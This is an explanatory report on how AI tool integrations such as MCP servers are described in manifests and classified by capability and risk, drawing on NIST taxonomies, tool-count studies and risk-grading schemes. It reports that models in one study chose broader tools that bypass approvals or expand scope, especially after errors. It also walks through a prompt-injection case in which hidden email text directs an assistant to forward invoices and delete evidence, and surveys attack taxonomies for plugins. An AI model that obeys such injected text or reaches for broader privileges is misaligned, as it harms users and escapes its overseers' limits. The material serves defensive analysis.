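# Describing what AI tools may do: capability and risk taxonomies, and the contents of tool manifests

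## What is an AI tool integration, and why describe it in a shared vocabulary?

An AI tool integration is a package of functions added to an AI application so that its language model can do more than write text, such as search a mailbox, run a program or move money. Each function is called a tool. Products use different names for the package, such as plugin, connector or MCP server. One newer kind, the skill, is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task. An agent here is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, often over many steps with no person stepping in. Third parties write many of these integrations, so the people who rely on one often know it only through its manifest, a machine-readable file or message in which the developer declares what the integration is, what it does and what it needs.

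Tools set the limits of what an agent can do. For example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user has enabled a Drive tool, or a browser or code tool together with the credentials (Stein, 2026, *How are AI agents used?*). Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published between November 2024 and February 2026. Over those sixteen months, tools that change something (edit a file, send an email, make a payment) rose from 27% to 65% of all use, and the share of tools that only read or analyse fell accordingly. Stein estimated use from software downloads, so the figures only indirectly measure how often agents called the tools.

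All the tools in that count follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which programs called servers offer tools to AI applications. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, a fourfold rise within the year. Other ways of connecting a tool to a model use much the same basic exchange.

### One tool call, step by step

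Suppose a developer publishes a mail integration with three tools: `search_mail` finds messages that match a query, `send_mail` sends a message to an address, and `delete_mail` removes a message. A user who has installed it asks an assistant to find the plumber's invoice and forward it to an accountant.

1. The client, which is the application that runs the model, sends the integration's server a request for its tools (in MCP, a `tools/list` message). The server returns one entry per tool, with a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a formal list of the arguments that the tool accepts.
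2. The client puts these entries into the model's input along with the user's request. With OpenAI's models they go into the system message, the block of standing instructions at the start, and OpenAI's *Function calling* warns developers that every definition uses up part of the model's limited input length.
3. The model picks a tool and writes out a structured request, in this case `search_mail` with the query "plumber invoice".
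4. The client runs the call, asks the user first, or refuses. If it goes ahead, it passes the request to the server (a `tools/call` message), and the server's code searches the mailbox.
5. The result comes back to the client, which adds it to the model's input. The model then answers the user or writes another request, here `send_mail` with the accountant's address, and the cycle starts again.

The names of the parts vary. In the Model Context Protocol documentation (2026), the application is the "host", and a "client" is a component inside it that holds the connection to one server. The wider sense of "client", meaning the whole application, is more useful for discussing who decides whether a call goes ahead.

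At no point does the model run anything or see the code that does. Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it to developers in these words: "Claude never receives your implementation". This holds wherever the code runs, whether on the user's own machine, on the integration developer's server or, for a few tools such as web search, on the AI company's. Everything the model has to go on for `delete_mail` might be this:

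```json
{
  "name": "delete_mail",
  "description": "Delete a message from the user's mailbox",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "message_id": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["message_id"]
  }
}
```

The entry doesn't specify whether the message goes to a bin or is permanently deleted, or whether the server keeps a copy. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) calls this the "visibility gap". The model has to act as though the description were a faithful and sufficiently complete summary of the code. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) formalizes the same point by defining each tool as a tuple of name, description, schema and implementation. The selection function takes the user's query and the metadata of the available tools, and returns one tool or none. It does not take the implementation as input, so two versions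 of `delete_mail` with the same entry but different code would look identical to the model.

The description therefore serves two purposes, but the advice developers get is mostly about one of them. OpenAI's guide proposes an "intern test", which checks whether a person could use the function correctly given only the text the model gets. This is a good test of whether the model will call `delete_mail` at the right moment with a valid message number. But an entry can pass it and still omit what a cautious user would most want to know.

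### Prompt injection

Whatever a tool returns becomes part of the model's input. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model reads instructions hidden in content and follows them as if its user had given them. An attacker might send the user an email with a line of white text on a white background that tells any AI assistant to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address and then delete the email. When `search_mail` returns that email, the model may follow the instructions by calling `send_mail` and `delete_mail`. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails that target both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

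Prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. In SQL injection, an older attack, text from a source such as a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by keeping data and commands apart. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and the NCSC says it has no inherent distinction between data and instructions to enforce. Researchers are trying to detect injected text, train models to prioritise real instructions, and mark which part of the input is data. The NCSC regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it.

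In the invoice attack, all three tools do exactly what their manifest entries declare, so accurate declarations alone do not stop it. They could still help a client notice that `search_mail` brings in text from strangers and `send_mail` sends text out, and so ask the user before calling `send_mail`. The risk also depends on which tools are installed because, as Stein points out, an agent can act on a malicious instruction only if it has a tool to act with.

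### Capability, permission, effect and risk

People discussing tools often slide between four things that need separate words.

A **capability** is what a tool is able to do, whether or not anyone allows it. If the code behind `delete_mail` can remove any message in any folder, that is its capability. A **permission** is what a user, an administrator or a platform allows the tool to do. For example, an administrator might confine `delete_mail` to the drafts folder. Permissions can also change which tools appear. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification lets a server return only the tools that the caller's authorisation covers, so two people with the same integration can receive different lists.

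The term "read-only" shows why the difference matters. It can mean that the code has no way to write, or that the code could write but its current credentials don't allow it. In the second case, the tool stops being read-only as soon as someone issues it credentials that allow writing.

An **effect** is a change or data flow that a call causes outside the model, such as the deletion of a message. Reading data also counts as an effect. `search_mail` doesn't change the mailbox, but it moves private correspondence into the client and, if the model runs elsewhere, to the company that runs the model.

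**Risk** is how likely harm is and how bad it would be. It depends on where a tool is used. The same deletion is trivial in a test account with nightly backups and serious in the mailbox of a law firm under a court order to preserve its records. Risk also depends on which other tools are present. In a March 2026 post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol wrote that a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous on its own. A developer can therefore state a tool's capabilities with some authority but can at best guess at its risk, because that depends on other people's circumstances.

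The word "capability" has at least three other meanings in the literature. Researchers who evaluate AI systems use it to mean a model's skill, for instance at writing code. In computer security, a capability is a token that both identifies a resource and entitles whoever holds it to use that resource. This is the sense in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification's warning that, on servers that authenticate their callers, "a handle is a name, not a capability". Within MCP, a capability is also a feature that one side announces to the other, in an exchange the MCP architecture guide calls "capability negotiation". A server that announces the `tools` capability discloses only that it offers tools, not whether they fetch the weather or withdraw money from a bank account.

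A declaration can be a hint, which informs a decision but may be false, or a contract, which is enforced. "This tool never deletes mail" is a hint when it appears in a manifest, and becomes a contract when the mail provider issues the integration a credential that does not cover deletion. MCP's annotations, optional fields that a server can use to describe a tool's behaviour, are hints by design, and the specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

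### Who reads a manifest

At least seven kinds of reader have a use for the mail integration's manifest, and each has a different decision to take.

| Reader | Decision | What would help with the mail integration |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which tool to call, and with what arguments | `search_mail` finds messages and needs a query |
| Client | Run the call, ask the user first, or refuse | Whether `delete_mail` erases for good |
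| User | Install or not | Whether the developer's server keeps copies of mail |
| Administrator | Allow or block for an organisation | Whether `send_mail` can reach outside addresses |
| Registry (a catalogue of integrations) | List or refuse | Who the publisher is, and whether the declarations match the code |
| Incident investigator | What kind of tool was involved | Which version ran, and what it could send or delete |
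| Public authority | Which kinds of tool need attention | A category that keeps its meaning from year to year |

In principle, the client's decision is the main safeguard, since it comes up at every call. MCP's specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, and that applications show which tools the model has. In practice, much is decided earlier, at installation. The protocol's maintainers observed in their March 2026 post that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust and draw no further distinctions. A user who installs the mail integration may therefore have decided, without knowing it, how freely the assistant can delete messages later.

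Anthropic now lets an administrator authorise a connector for a whole organisation. Employees then find it connected at their first login, so they all rely on one person's reading of its manifest. Registry operators make an even earlier choice when they decide which tools to list. Anthropic's directory lists more than 950 MCP servers, and most of its users will probably never come across the ones Anthropic rejects.

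Investigators and public authorities look at tools in bulk or after the fact. Stein's count included a trial project with the UK government's financial authorities to track tools that let agents carry out financial transactions. Such work requires a way to recognise a payment tool among tens of thousands of entries whose authors described them however they liked.

### The case for a common vocabulary, and a doubt

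In August 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made the case for common terms in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*. It came out of a January 2025 workshop with about 140 experts, which NIST held with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's contact point for AI companies on testing. NIST observed that nobody had yet attempted a comprehensive taxonomy of agent tools, and gave two main uses for one.

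One use of a shared vocabulary is to pass information down the supply chain. A developer who builds an agent can tell the firms that make products from it what its tools can do and where their limits are. For example, a company might buy a customer service agent with a built-in mail integration. Before connecting it to a live support inbox, the company needs to know that the agent can delete messages, and the terms used to describe this must mean the same thing to the company and the seller.

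With a shared vocabulary, outside researchers and users could also report flaws and incidents by category of tool. Someone who discovers that hidden text in an email can trigger `send_mail` can report a fault in that one integration. It is more useful to report the problem as a combination of a tool that reads strangers' messages and a tool that sends messages, because the makers of other mail, chat and calendar integrations can then see that it applies to them.

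These benefits are expected, but NIST cited no case in which a shared vocabulary had improved a report or prevented a loss, so the argument rests on plausibility alone. Within that limit it seems sound, because firms cannot compare declarations, and authorities cannot count them, if every developer words them differently.

It is much less clear whether one vocabulary can serve all seven readers. The workshop's participants came up with seven ways to sort tools, including by function, access and severity of harm. NIST did not choose between them and suggested that the parties might do well to create taxonomies for their own needs. MCP's maintainers found a similar split among their users. Developers of autonomous agents regard confirmation prompts as a hindrance and prefer to confine the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage it can do, so they barely notice annotations.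 Companies that deploy agents across a workforce want far more annotations than exist.

The readers' needs also conflict over length. OpenAI advises developers to shorten descriptions when they run into input limits, and to start a turn with fewer than about 20 functions. But an investigator or an administrator would want a full account of every effect. This conflict is fairly easy to settle, because a client can use most of a manifest itself without including it in the model's input.

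Disagreement over what counts as risky is harder to settle. A "high risk" label on `delete_mail` is useful only to readers whose circumstances resemble those the developer had in mind. The description "Erases messages permanently, with no way to restore them" is useful to both the law firm and the owner of the test account, though they will act on it differently. A shared vocabulary is therefore more likely to be widely used if it describes capabilities and effects rather than grades of risk. Each reader would still have to decide what to do with those facts, and a user about to click "install" is the least likely to do that work.

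## How can tools be classified by what they do?

The seven approaches from NIST's January 2025 workshop amount to seven different questions about a tool. A reader can answer some of them from the tool's code, but others have no answer until someone has installed the tool and decided how to run it.

| Approach | Question | In the mail integration | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | What does the tool let the model do? | `delete_mail` removes a message | The tool |
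| Access patterns | Does it reach outside resources, and can it have write permission? | `search_mail` brings in text from strangers | The tool and its set-up |
| Risk | How severe are the possible harms, do effects linger, and are they reversible? | Whether a lost message matters | Mostly the deployment |
| Reliability | Does the tool work consistently, and can a given model use it consistently? | Whether the model passes the right message number | The tool and the model |
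| Modality | Does the model use it through text, robot commands or something else? | Text | The tool |
| Monitoring | Do existing logs show what it did? | Whether the mail provider records deletions | The tool and its surroundings |
| Autonomy | How far can the agent use it without the user stepping in? | Whether the client asks before `send_mail` | The deployment |

NIST notes that risk depends on deployment conditions, and that access patterns, autonomy and some other approaches may depend on how the tool is implemented. The remaining entries in the last column follow from the questions. Only functionality and modality are properties of the tool alone, and modality barely distinguishes MCP tools, because they all take structured text.

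That makes functionality the natural starting point for a developer. Risk, however, depends on the code as well as the deployment, because the code largely determines whether a deleted message can be recovered.

Some participants wanted to cross several taxonomies with one another. NIST worked out two in detail, one by function and one by access.

### Perception, reasoning and action

The functional taxonomy has three purposes, which divide into eleven types.

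| Purpose | Type | Examples from NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sensors | Internal database, monitoring, diagnostics, screen reading, voice, internet search, physical world |
| Reasoning | Planning | Breaking down tasks, path-finding models |
| | Analysis | Scratchpads, calculators, simulations |
| | Resource management | Memory, self-management |
| Action | Authentication | Login, CAPTCHA, wallet |
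| | Computer use | Operating an application, a website or a whole computer |
| | Running code | Code interpreter, file operations |
| | Software extensions | Calendar, social media API |
| | Physical extensions | Robotic arm, laboratory tools |
| | Human interaction | Phone calls |
| | Agent interaction | Sub-agents, third-party agents |

`search_mail` belongs with the sensors, next to internal databases. `delete_mail` is an action, and the closest type is software extensions, since a mail service is much like a calendar service. `send_mail` is harder to place because it works through a software extension, but a person reads the result, which makes it human interaction too. When Stein turned this table into labelling instructions, he expanded the entry for human interaction to include messaging but kept third-party services under software extensions, so `send_mail` fits both.

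The types aren't all defined on the same basis. "Software extensions" describes the means, "human interaction" describes whom the tool reaches, and "authentication" describes a purpose. Payments have no type of their own. A wallet counts as authentication, but Stein's instructions give executing a trade as an example of a software extension. The table lists file operations under action, yet Stein elsewhere gives `read_file` as a typical perception tool. Memory is classed as reasoning, although a tool that saves notes for a later session changes something outside the model.

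Tools that do several things at once don't fit in a single cell. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Tools Anyway?*, had already proposed a similar split into perception, action and computation, but they let a tool belong to more than one category. Their clearest example is a tool that runs database queries, since one query can read a table (perception), count its rows by group (computation) and write the counts into another table (action). The mail integration could also span categories. If `search_mail` marks every message it returns as read, it changes the mailbox, which affects users who rely on unread messages as a to-do list.

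### Reading and writing, trusted and untrusted

NIST classifies access in a two-way table, by what a tool may do and by where the agent works. The examples in the table are whole agent systems rather than single tools.

| | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted environment | Retrieval-augmented generation (looking up passages in a document collection before answering) | Use of one application through its screen or API | Coding agent in a trusted code repository |
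| Untrusted environment | Deep research (long searches of the web) | Browser use | Computer use |

The columns are fairly easy to apply to the mail tools. `search_mail` only reads, provided it doesn't mark messages. The other two each make one kind of change, so they belong in the middle column, constrained write. But that column covers both a `delete_mail` that an administrator has confined to the drafts folder and one that can permanently erase anything in the mailbox. NIST expects that others may want to add finer grades of write permission.

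Choosing between the trusted and untrusted rows is harder. `search_mail` seems to belong in the untrusted row because, although the mailbox is the user's, anyone with the address can send it a prompt injection. `delete_mail` might count as trusted on its own, since it touches only the user's own messages. But if the same agent has just read a stranger's email, the instruction to delete may have come from the stranger. The right row therefore depends on what else the agent can read, which the developer of a single tool can't know. A calculator doesn't fit in any cell because it neither reads from an environment nor writes to one.

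### Sorting 177,436 real tools

Stein applied the functional taxonomy to real tools, starting with 73,338 possible MCP servers from GitHub and the Smithery registry. Stein dropped duplicates and projects that no GitHub user had starred. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then removed entries that were only documentation or unrelated code, which left 19,388 servers. The model also extracted each tool's name and description from the project's README. The labels therefore depend on developers' descriptions of their tools, so a `search_mail` tool that secretly deleted messages would have counted as a perception tool.

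To classify a tool by what Stein calls direct impact, the model received the tool's name, description and input schema, some context about its server, and a numbered list of the functional taxonomy's types. It had to reply with a single number, or "None" if the case was unclear, so even a tool that both reads and writes got only one label.

The generality label applied to the whole server. A server is narrow-purpose if it reaches a constrained environment, such as one company's API, and general-purpose if it reaches an open one, such as the web or any file on a computer. A mail integration built on one provider's API would presumably be narrow-purpose, even though `send_mail` can reach anybody with an email address.

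The task domain came from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks they involve. Its 18,796 tasks are too many to fit into a model's input, so Stein grouped them into 400 clusters under 12 headings. For each tool, the model picked a heading, then a cluster, then a task, choosing from roughly 92 options in total across the three steps.

To measure stakes, Stein used an O\*NET survey that asks workers how their decisions usually affect other people, or their employer's reputation or finances. Each occupation has a score from 0 to 100, and Stein gave each tool the score of the occupation it supports. Stein called scores below 50 low stakes and scores above 75 high stakes.

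The survey score measures the importance of a job, which can be quite different from the importance of a tool call. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations mostly help with the less consequential parts of the job. Medical tools, for instance, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. The score also can't distinguish a `delete_mail` that moves messages to a bin from one that erases them. It is still somewhat useful for seeing where tools are accumulating. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration, and high-stakes financial occupations have more action tools than the overall pattern would predict.

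### What the counts show

If each published tool counts once, 50.6% of the tools in Stein's sample are for perception, 13.4% for reasoning and 36.0% for action. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) divided tools on Smithery into stateful ones, which store or modify something, and stateless ones, which do not. Stateless tools outnumbered stateful ones by two to one, which is close to Stein's split of 64% perception and reasoning tools to 36% action tools. The samples and definitions differ, so the match may be partly luck, but the division between tools that change something and tools that don't seems fairly stable.

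The rise of action tools from 27% to 65% refers to their use, for which the evidence is weaker. (Stein's shorter web summary gives the starting point as 24%.) Stein attributes the rise mainly to tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. The rise was steeper among tools from registered companies, from 21% to 71%.

These percentages come from monthly downloads on npm and PyPI, the standard sources of JavaScript and Python packages. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to this download data. Downloads count installations rather than use, so a developer who sets up the same server on ten new virtual machines may add ten to the count, while an office worker who uses a remotely hosted connector all day adds nothing. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

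Downloads are also counted per server, so Stein had to assume that each download meant one use of every tool on the server. Each download of the mail integration therefore counts as one search, one sent message and one deletion, and two-thirds of its use would be classified as action even if every user only searched. Because 13 servers account for 79.3% of the npm downloads, a few wrong labels could also shift the totals. The growth in downloads of servers that can act is still probably real, because it is large and a well-known kind of product drives it.

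Stein's study of payments, the part done with the UK's financial authorities, used a narrower scale. The model rated each server from 0 to 4:

- 0: no payment function
- 1: shows information about payments, such as invoices
- 2: creates a payment request or link
- 3: pays through a third party such as PayPal
- 4: pays directly, for example by a cryptocurrency transfer

The number of servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein noted a trend towards cryptocurrency, where payments are harder to reverse and regulators see less. The scale separates making a payment link from sending the money, while the functional taxonomy would class both as action. The scale tends to undercount payment servers, however, because an example in the instructions directed the model to assume that a poorly documented server does not handle payments.

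The share of tools assigned to each task domain depends heavily on the classification scheme, and the totals from the studies below cannot be added together or checked against one another. Stein put 67% of tools under software development and IT. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, extracted 1,328,233 tools from source code and found that 85% served domains other than these. The samples differ, since Tang and colleagues drew on 17 marketplaces. The headings probably matter as well, because one as broad as "design, implement, and maintain diverse IT systems" can take in almost any tool that connects to software. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) uses different categories, of which "platform operation" is the largest, at 44.4% of tools,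 while terminal execution accounts for 5.0%.

Much finer categories avoid some of this. Tang and colleagues sorted their tools into 58,915 "capabilities", each of which is one operation on one kind of resource. For example, 18 tools from different servers share the capability of sending an email through Gmail. In a test sample, 87% of tools were put in the right category. Grouping candidate tools this way also raised the task completion rates of four language models, by up to 12 percentage points when there were many candidates. Categories this fine are useful for finding a substitute for a broken tool, but an administrator could hardly write rules for all of them, and nearly a quarter contain only one tool. Tools within a category can also differ widely in how many security alerts they raise and how well their developers maintain them.

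### Do people agree on the labels?

A category is useful in a manifest only if different people apply it the same way. Stein recruited 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning. Six labelled 100 servers each and eight labelled 100 tools each, without seeing the model's answers.

| Label | Agreement between people and model | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Direct impact, per tool | 81% | 0.7 |
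| Type, where direct impact matched | 85% | 0.5 |
| Generality, per server | 72% | 0.3 |
| Task domain, per server | 78% | 0.32 |
| Task domain, per tool | 74% | 0.57 |
| Payment scale, per server | 83% | 0.42 |

Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. If Pₒ is the share of cases on which labellers agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by luck, then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

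Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people sort 100 tools into "reads" and "writes" and agree on 88. If each calls half the tools "reads", they would agree on 50 by chance, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.76. If each calls 90 of them "reads", they would agree on 82 by chance (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), and kappa falls to 0.33. The raw agreement is the same in both cases, but in the second it is much weaker evidence that the two people understand the categories the same way.

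Researchers often call values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate" and up to 0.80 "substantial". These bands are a convention, and *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses them for surgeons' readings of shoulder fractures, calls them arbitrary.

In Stein's table, the percentages measure agreement between people and the model, while kappa measures agreement among the people, at least for the three main labels, so one can't be calculated from the other. Chance agreement between people and the model can still be estimated by assuming that labellers used each category about as often as the model did. For direct impact, chance agreement would be about 40%, so 81% is a strong result. For generality, where about a fifth of published servers are general-purpose, it would be about 67%. The 72% that Stein measured is barely above that, and the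 kappa of 0.3 confirms that people did not share a clear idea of what "general" meant.

Task domain is less clear-cut. About two-thirds of the servers fall under a single heading, and kappa tends to be low when one answer dominates. In an extreme case from *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), two people agreed 96.6% of the time on whether a bug report included a summary, yet kappa was close to zero because nearly every report had one. The same effect may partly explain the kappa of 0.32 for task domain. Kappa is higher for single tools, at 0.57. The labels become less reliable at the finer levels of O\*NET, where even two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed less than 70% of the time.

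Agreement on the eleven types is also lower than the 85% suggests, because that figure covers only tools on which the person and the model had already agreed about direct impact. Multiplying it by the rate of agreement on direct impact gives a full match for about 69% of tools.

### What this means for developers who label their own tools

Developers would have an advantage over Stein's volunteers because they know their own code. Some of the disagreement in the study probably came from descriptions that lacked detail, and a developer doesn't have to guess whether a tool writes to a database. But knowing the code doesn't help when the categories are ambiguous. The developer of `send_mail` knows what it does and still has to choose between "software extensions" and "human interaction".

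Self-labelling would also hide the disagreement, because each tool would have only one person's label. The 18 developers whose tools send Gmail messages would choose labels separately, so a client that asks the user before every "human interaction" would ask before using some of these tools but not others. A developer may also prefer whichever label leads to fewer interruptions.

Closed questions should help. In *CroissantMiner* (2026), 22 people filled in 30 fields describing machine-learning datasets from 102 papers, and they agreed more on fields with constrained answers than on open-ended ones. But a short list of answers is not enough by itself, since generality had only two possible answers and still did worst in Stein's test. The question also has to be about something a developer can look up, such as whether a call changes anything outside the model, rather than whether the environment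 is unconstrained. Letting developers tick several answers, as Wang and colleagues' categories allow, would accommodate the database tool and a `search_mail` that marks messages as read.

On this evidence, standard-setters could reasonably ask developers whether a tool reads, computes or changes something, but should be wary of asking how general it is. The last category, action, is broad. It includes creating a calendar entry, permanently deleting a message and transferring cryptocurrency, and it accounts for most of the downloads in the study. Stein suggests dividing it by how long a change lasts, whether it can be reversed, how much it modifies and how consequential it is, possibly with different rules for different sectors. The study did not test whether people would agree on those labels.

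## How can the risk of a tool be graded?

The term "action" covers both creating a calendar entry and permanently deleting data, so a client that wants to treat these actions differently needs a way to grade them. Researchers have published many taxonomies of tool risk, but the entries are of three kinds: harmful effects that a tool can cause, attacks on or through tools, and missing safeguards. A single incident can fall under all three, as when hidden text in an email leads an assistant to erase a signed contract from the mailbox.

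| Kind of taxonomy | How the mishap appears | Who could have warned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful effects | The user permanently loses a message | The developer of `delete_mail` |
| Attacks | A stranger misuses a tool through prompt injection | Security researchers |
| Missing safeguards | The client did not ask first, and nobody kept a backup | Whoever runs the client and the mail service |

Adding up entries from different lists would count this mishap three times. A developer filling in a manifest can also reliably describe only the first row.

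### Harmful effects

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) sorted the ways a tool can do more than a task requires into five types and built 544 test scenarios around those types.

| Risk type | What the broader tool does | Example for a mail integration | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority escalation | Uses administrator rights where a user's would do | Searches through the mail server's administrator account | 139 |
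| Safety bypass | Skips a validation or approval step | Sends a message without the usual sign-off | 116 |
| Scope expansion | Affects many users or resources instead of one | Deletes a message from every employee's mailbox | 99 |
| Data over-exposure | Retrieves or reveals more data than the task needs | Returns the whole mailbox to find one invoice | 99 |
| Temporal persistence | Makes a lasting change where a temporary one would do | Erases a message instead of moving it to the bin | 91 |

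Each scenario gave a model a task and six simulated tools, three narrow and three broad, any of which could complete it. The narrow tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection. Yang and colleagues counted how often a model used a broad tool within five turns while a suitable narrow one was still available. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made models more likely to use broad tools. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying two narrow tools in 35.

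The differences between the types seem real, at least in simulation. Qwen3-8B chose the broad tool in 87.1% of the safety bypass scenarios but only 37.4% of the scope expansion scenarios. The types are awkward as manifest entries, though, because each compares a tool with a task. The developer of `search_mail` could state in a manifest that one call can return fifty messages, but can't know whether that is more than some future task needs.

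### Attacks

In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) presented an early taxonomy of attacks involving ChatGPT plugins, a kind of tool integration that OpenAI has since replaced. They examined the manifests and interface specifications of 268 plugins from June 2023, and installed those that looked problematic. They grouped possible attacks by who might attack whom (plugins and users, plugins and the platform, or plugins and other plugins) and then by the attacker's goal. They judged 37 plugins capable of manipulating users, 35 of harvesting users' data and 27 of taking over an account on another service.

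Those figures count potential for harm, whether or not anyone intends it. One plugin turned conversations into PDF files by sending them to the developer's server. In the researchers' test, the conversation included login credentials, which reached the server without any attack. OpenAI replied that the reported issues posed no security risk to its platform. Iqbal and colleagues maintained that the issues put users, plugins and the platform at risk.

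In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) did similar work for the Model Context Protocol. They searched the protocol's specification for anything an attacker could control, forge or exhaust, and kept only threats that someone had demonstrated in a laboratory or in real use. They grouped the resulting 38 threats by remedy instead of by the attacker's goal. For example, one group calls for checks on the text of manifests, and another for proof of a server's identity. This grouping is more convenient for defenders because it shows which threats a single measure would address. They also reported that five security products together cover at most 18 of the 38 threats, but their entries for those products include only ten different threats, so the true coverage may be lower.

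One of the 38 comes from manifests themselves. Tool names, argument descriptions and example values can show an attacker what a server can do and which internal systems it connects to. Shen and colleagues recommend that servers authenticate clients before sending a manifest, and that developers remove sensitive details. Declaring a tool's effects more fully would slightly increase this risk.

An attack taxonomy is of limited use for ranking tools because the same attack can have different effects through different tools. A prompt injection might create an unwanted calendar entry through one tool and a bank transfer through another.

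### Missing safeguards

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk & Capability Framework for organisations that deploy agents. Many of the framework's entries are of the third kind. Its "capabilities" are actions that a whole agent system can take on its own, not what a single tool can do. Its draft register has four entries under tools. Three are weak or missing safeguards: weak authentication, no role-based access control, and no checks on the inputs that an agent passes to a tool. The fourth, tool poisoning, is an attack. Other parts of the register include effects, such as unauthorised business transactions.

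An organisation scores each applicable risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, drops those below its chosen thresholds, and adopts controls for the rest. It must adopt Level 0 controls and should adopt or adapt Level 1 controls, while Level 2 controls are recommended for high-risk systems. In a worked example, 38 risks apply to a hypothetical research agent. Thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood leave 10 risks, which lead to 17 controls.

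A second example, a hypothetical coding agent, shows how much these scores depend on the deployment. Deleting database tables gets only 3 for impact because the agent works in a staging environment, where developers test software before customers use it. The developer of the deletion tool could not have known it would be used there. Khoo and colleagues have not yet evaluated the framework empirically, so there is no evidence on whether two organisations would score the same agent alike.

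### Five dimensions of an effect

If effects are what a developer can declare, the next problem is how to grade them. Published schemes draw on at least five dimensions.

Severity is how bad the result could be. Khoo and colleagues relate it to the domain, the use, the sensitivity of the data and how critical the system is, most of which a tool's developer doesn't know. Stein's occupational scores have a related problem, since they measure the importance of a job. A developer can still give an upper limit on severity by stating, for example, whether one call can delete a single message or a whole mailbox.

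Reversibility is whether someone can undo a tool's effect. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that scores it from 0 to 1. For each tool that changes something, people first list which other tools reverse the change. Before a call, the system looks for a sequence of calls that would restore the earlier state, and it blocks the call if it finds no acceptable one. The check improved average results for four of the six agents tested on airline tasks, but people have to write new lists by hand for every new set of tools. The method also shows that reversibility depends partly on which other tools are installed. For example, if `delete_mail` moves messages to a bin and the integration has no tool for restoring them, the user can undo a deletion but the agent can't.

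The sensitivity of the data that a tool reads or reveals is hard for people to grade. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) had a language model label workplace requests as low, medium or high in sensitivity, and an expert independently labelled 60 of them. The model and the expert agreed on 60% of those requests. The expert split the ones that the model had labelled "medium" almost evenly across all three levels, and Noyan left the labels out of the evaluation. It is probably safer for a manifest to name the kind of data, such as private correspondence or payment details, and leave the grading to the reader.

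Reach is whether a tool call affects people other than the user. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) sorts tool calls into tiers from R0 to R3, with reading at R0. Creating a draft email is R1, and sending one to an outside recipient is R2. Moving a meeting is also R2 if it notifies the attendees. Reach often goes together with irreversibility, since other people may act on a message before the sender can correct it, but some effects on others can be at least partly undone. For example, a user can stop sharing a file with an outsider, although the outsider may remember what was in it.

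The last dimension is money or legal commitment. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) grades tools partly by whether they transfer value, which covers a bank transfer but not a promise. An assistant with `send_mail` but no payment tool could still accept a supplier's offer. Khoo and colleagues list inaccurate promises in official communications as a separate risk from unauthorised transactions.

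### What a level changes in practice

Most schemes reduce these dimensions to a few levels, and a level matters only if some part of the system acts on it. In Iyer and Babu's scheme, the risk level determines which tools the model can see. Each tool has a contract that states its description, the facts it needs and produces, an optional cost, a risk level, and any authorisation variables, which are facts that must be established before the tool becomes available.

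| Level | Examples | When the model sees the tool | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Searching, reading, summarising | When it is useful for the next step | 0 |
| Medium | Creating a draft, moving a file | Only once its authorisation variables are set | 1 |
| High | Sending, deleting, sharing, paying | Only once its authorisation variables are set | 4 |

For instance, `send_email` stays hidden until `recipient_confirmed` is set. If the model can't see a tool, an injected instruction can't make it call that tool, provided that the client also rejects calls to hidden tools. Medium and high tools face the same gate. They differ only in the penalty, which affects how the filter chooses between sequences of calls:

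score = number of calls + λ × sum of penalties

The filter selects the option with the lowest score, and the operator sets λ according to its tolerance for risk. A single call to a high-risk tool scores 1 + 4λ, while four calls to low-risk tools score 4. The filter therefore selects the four low-risk calls whenever λ is above 0.75.

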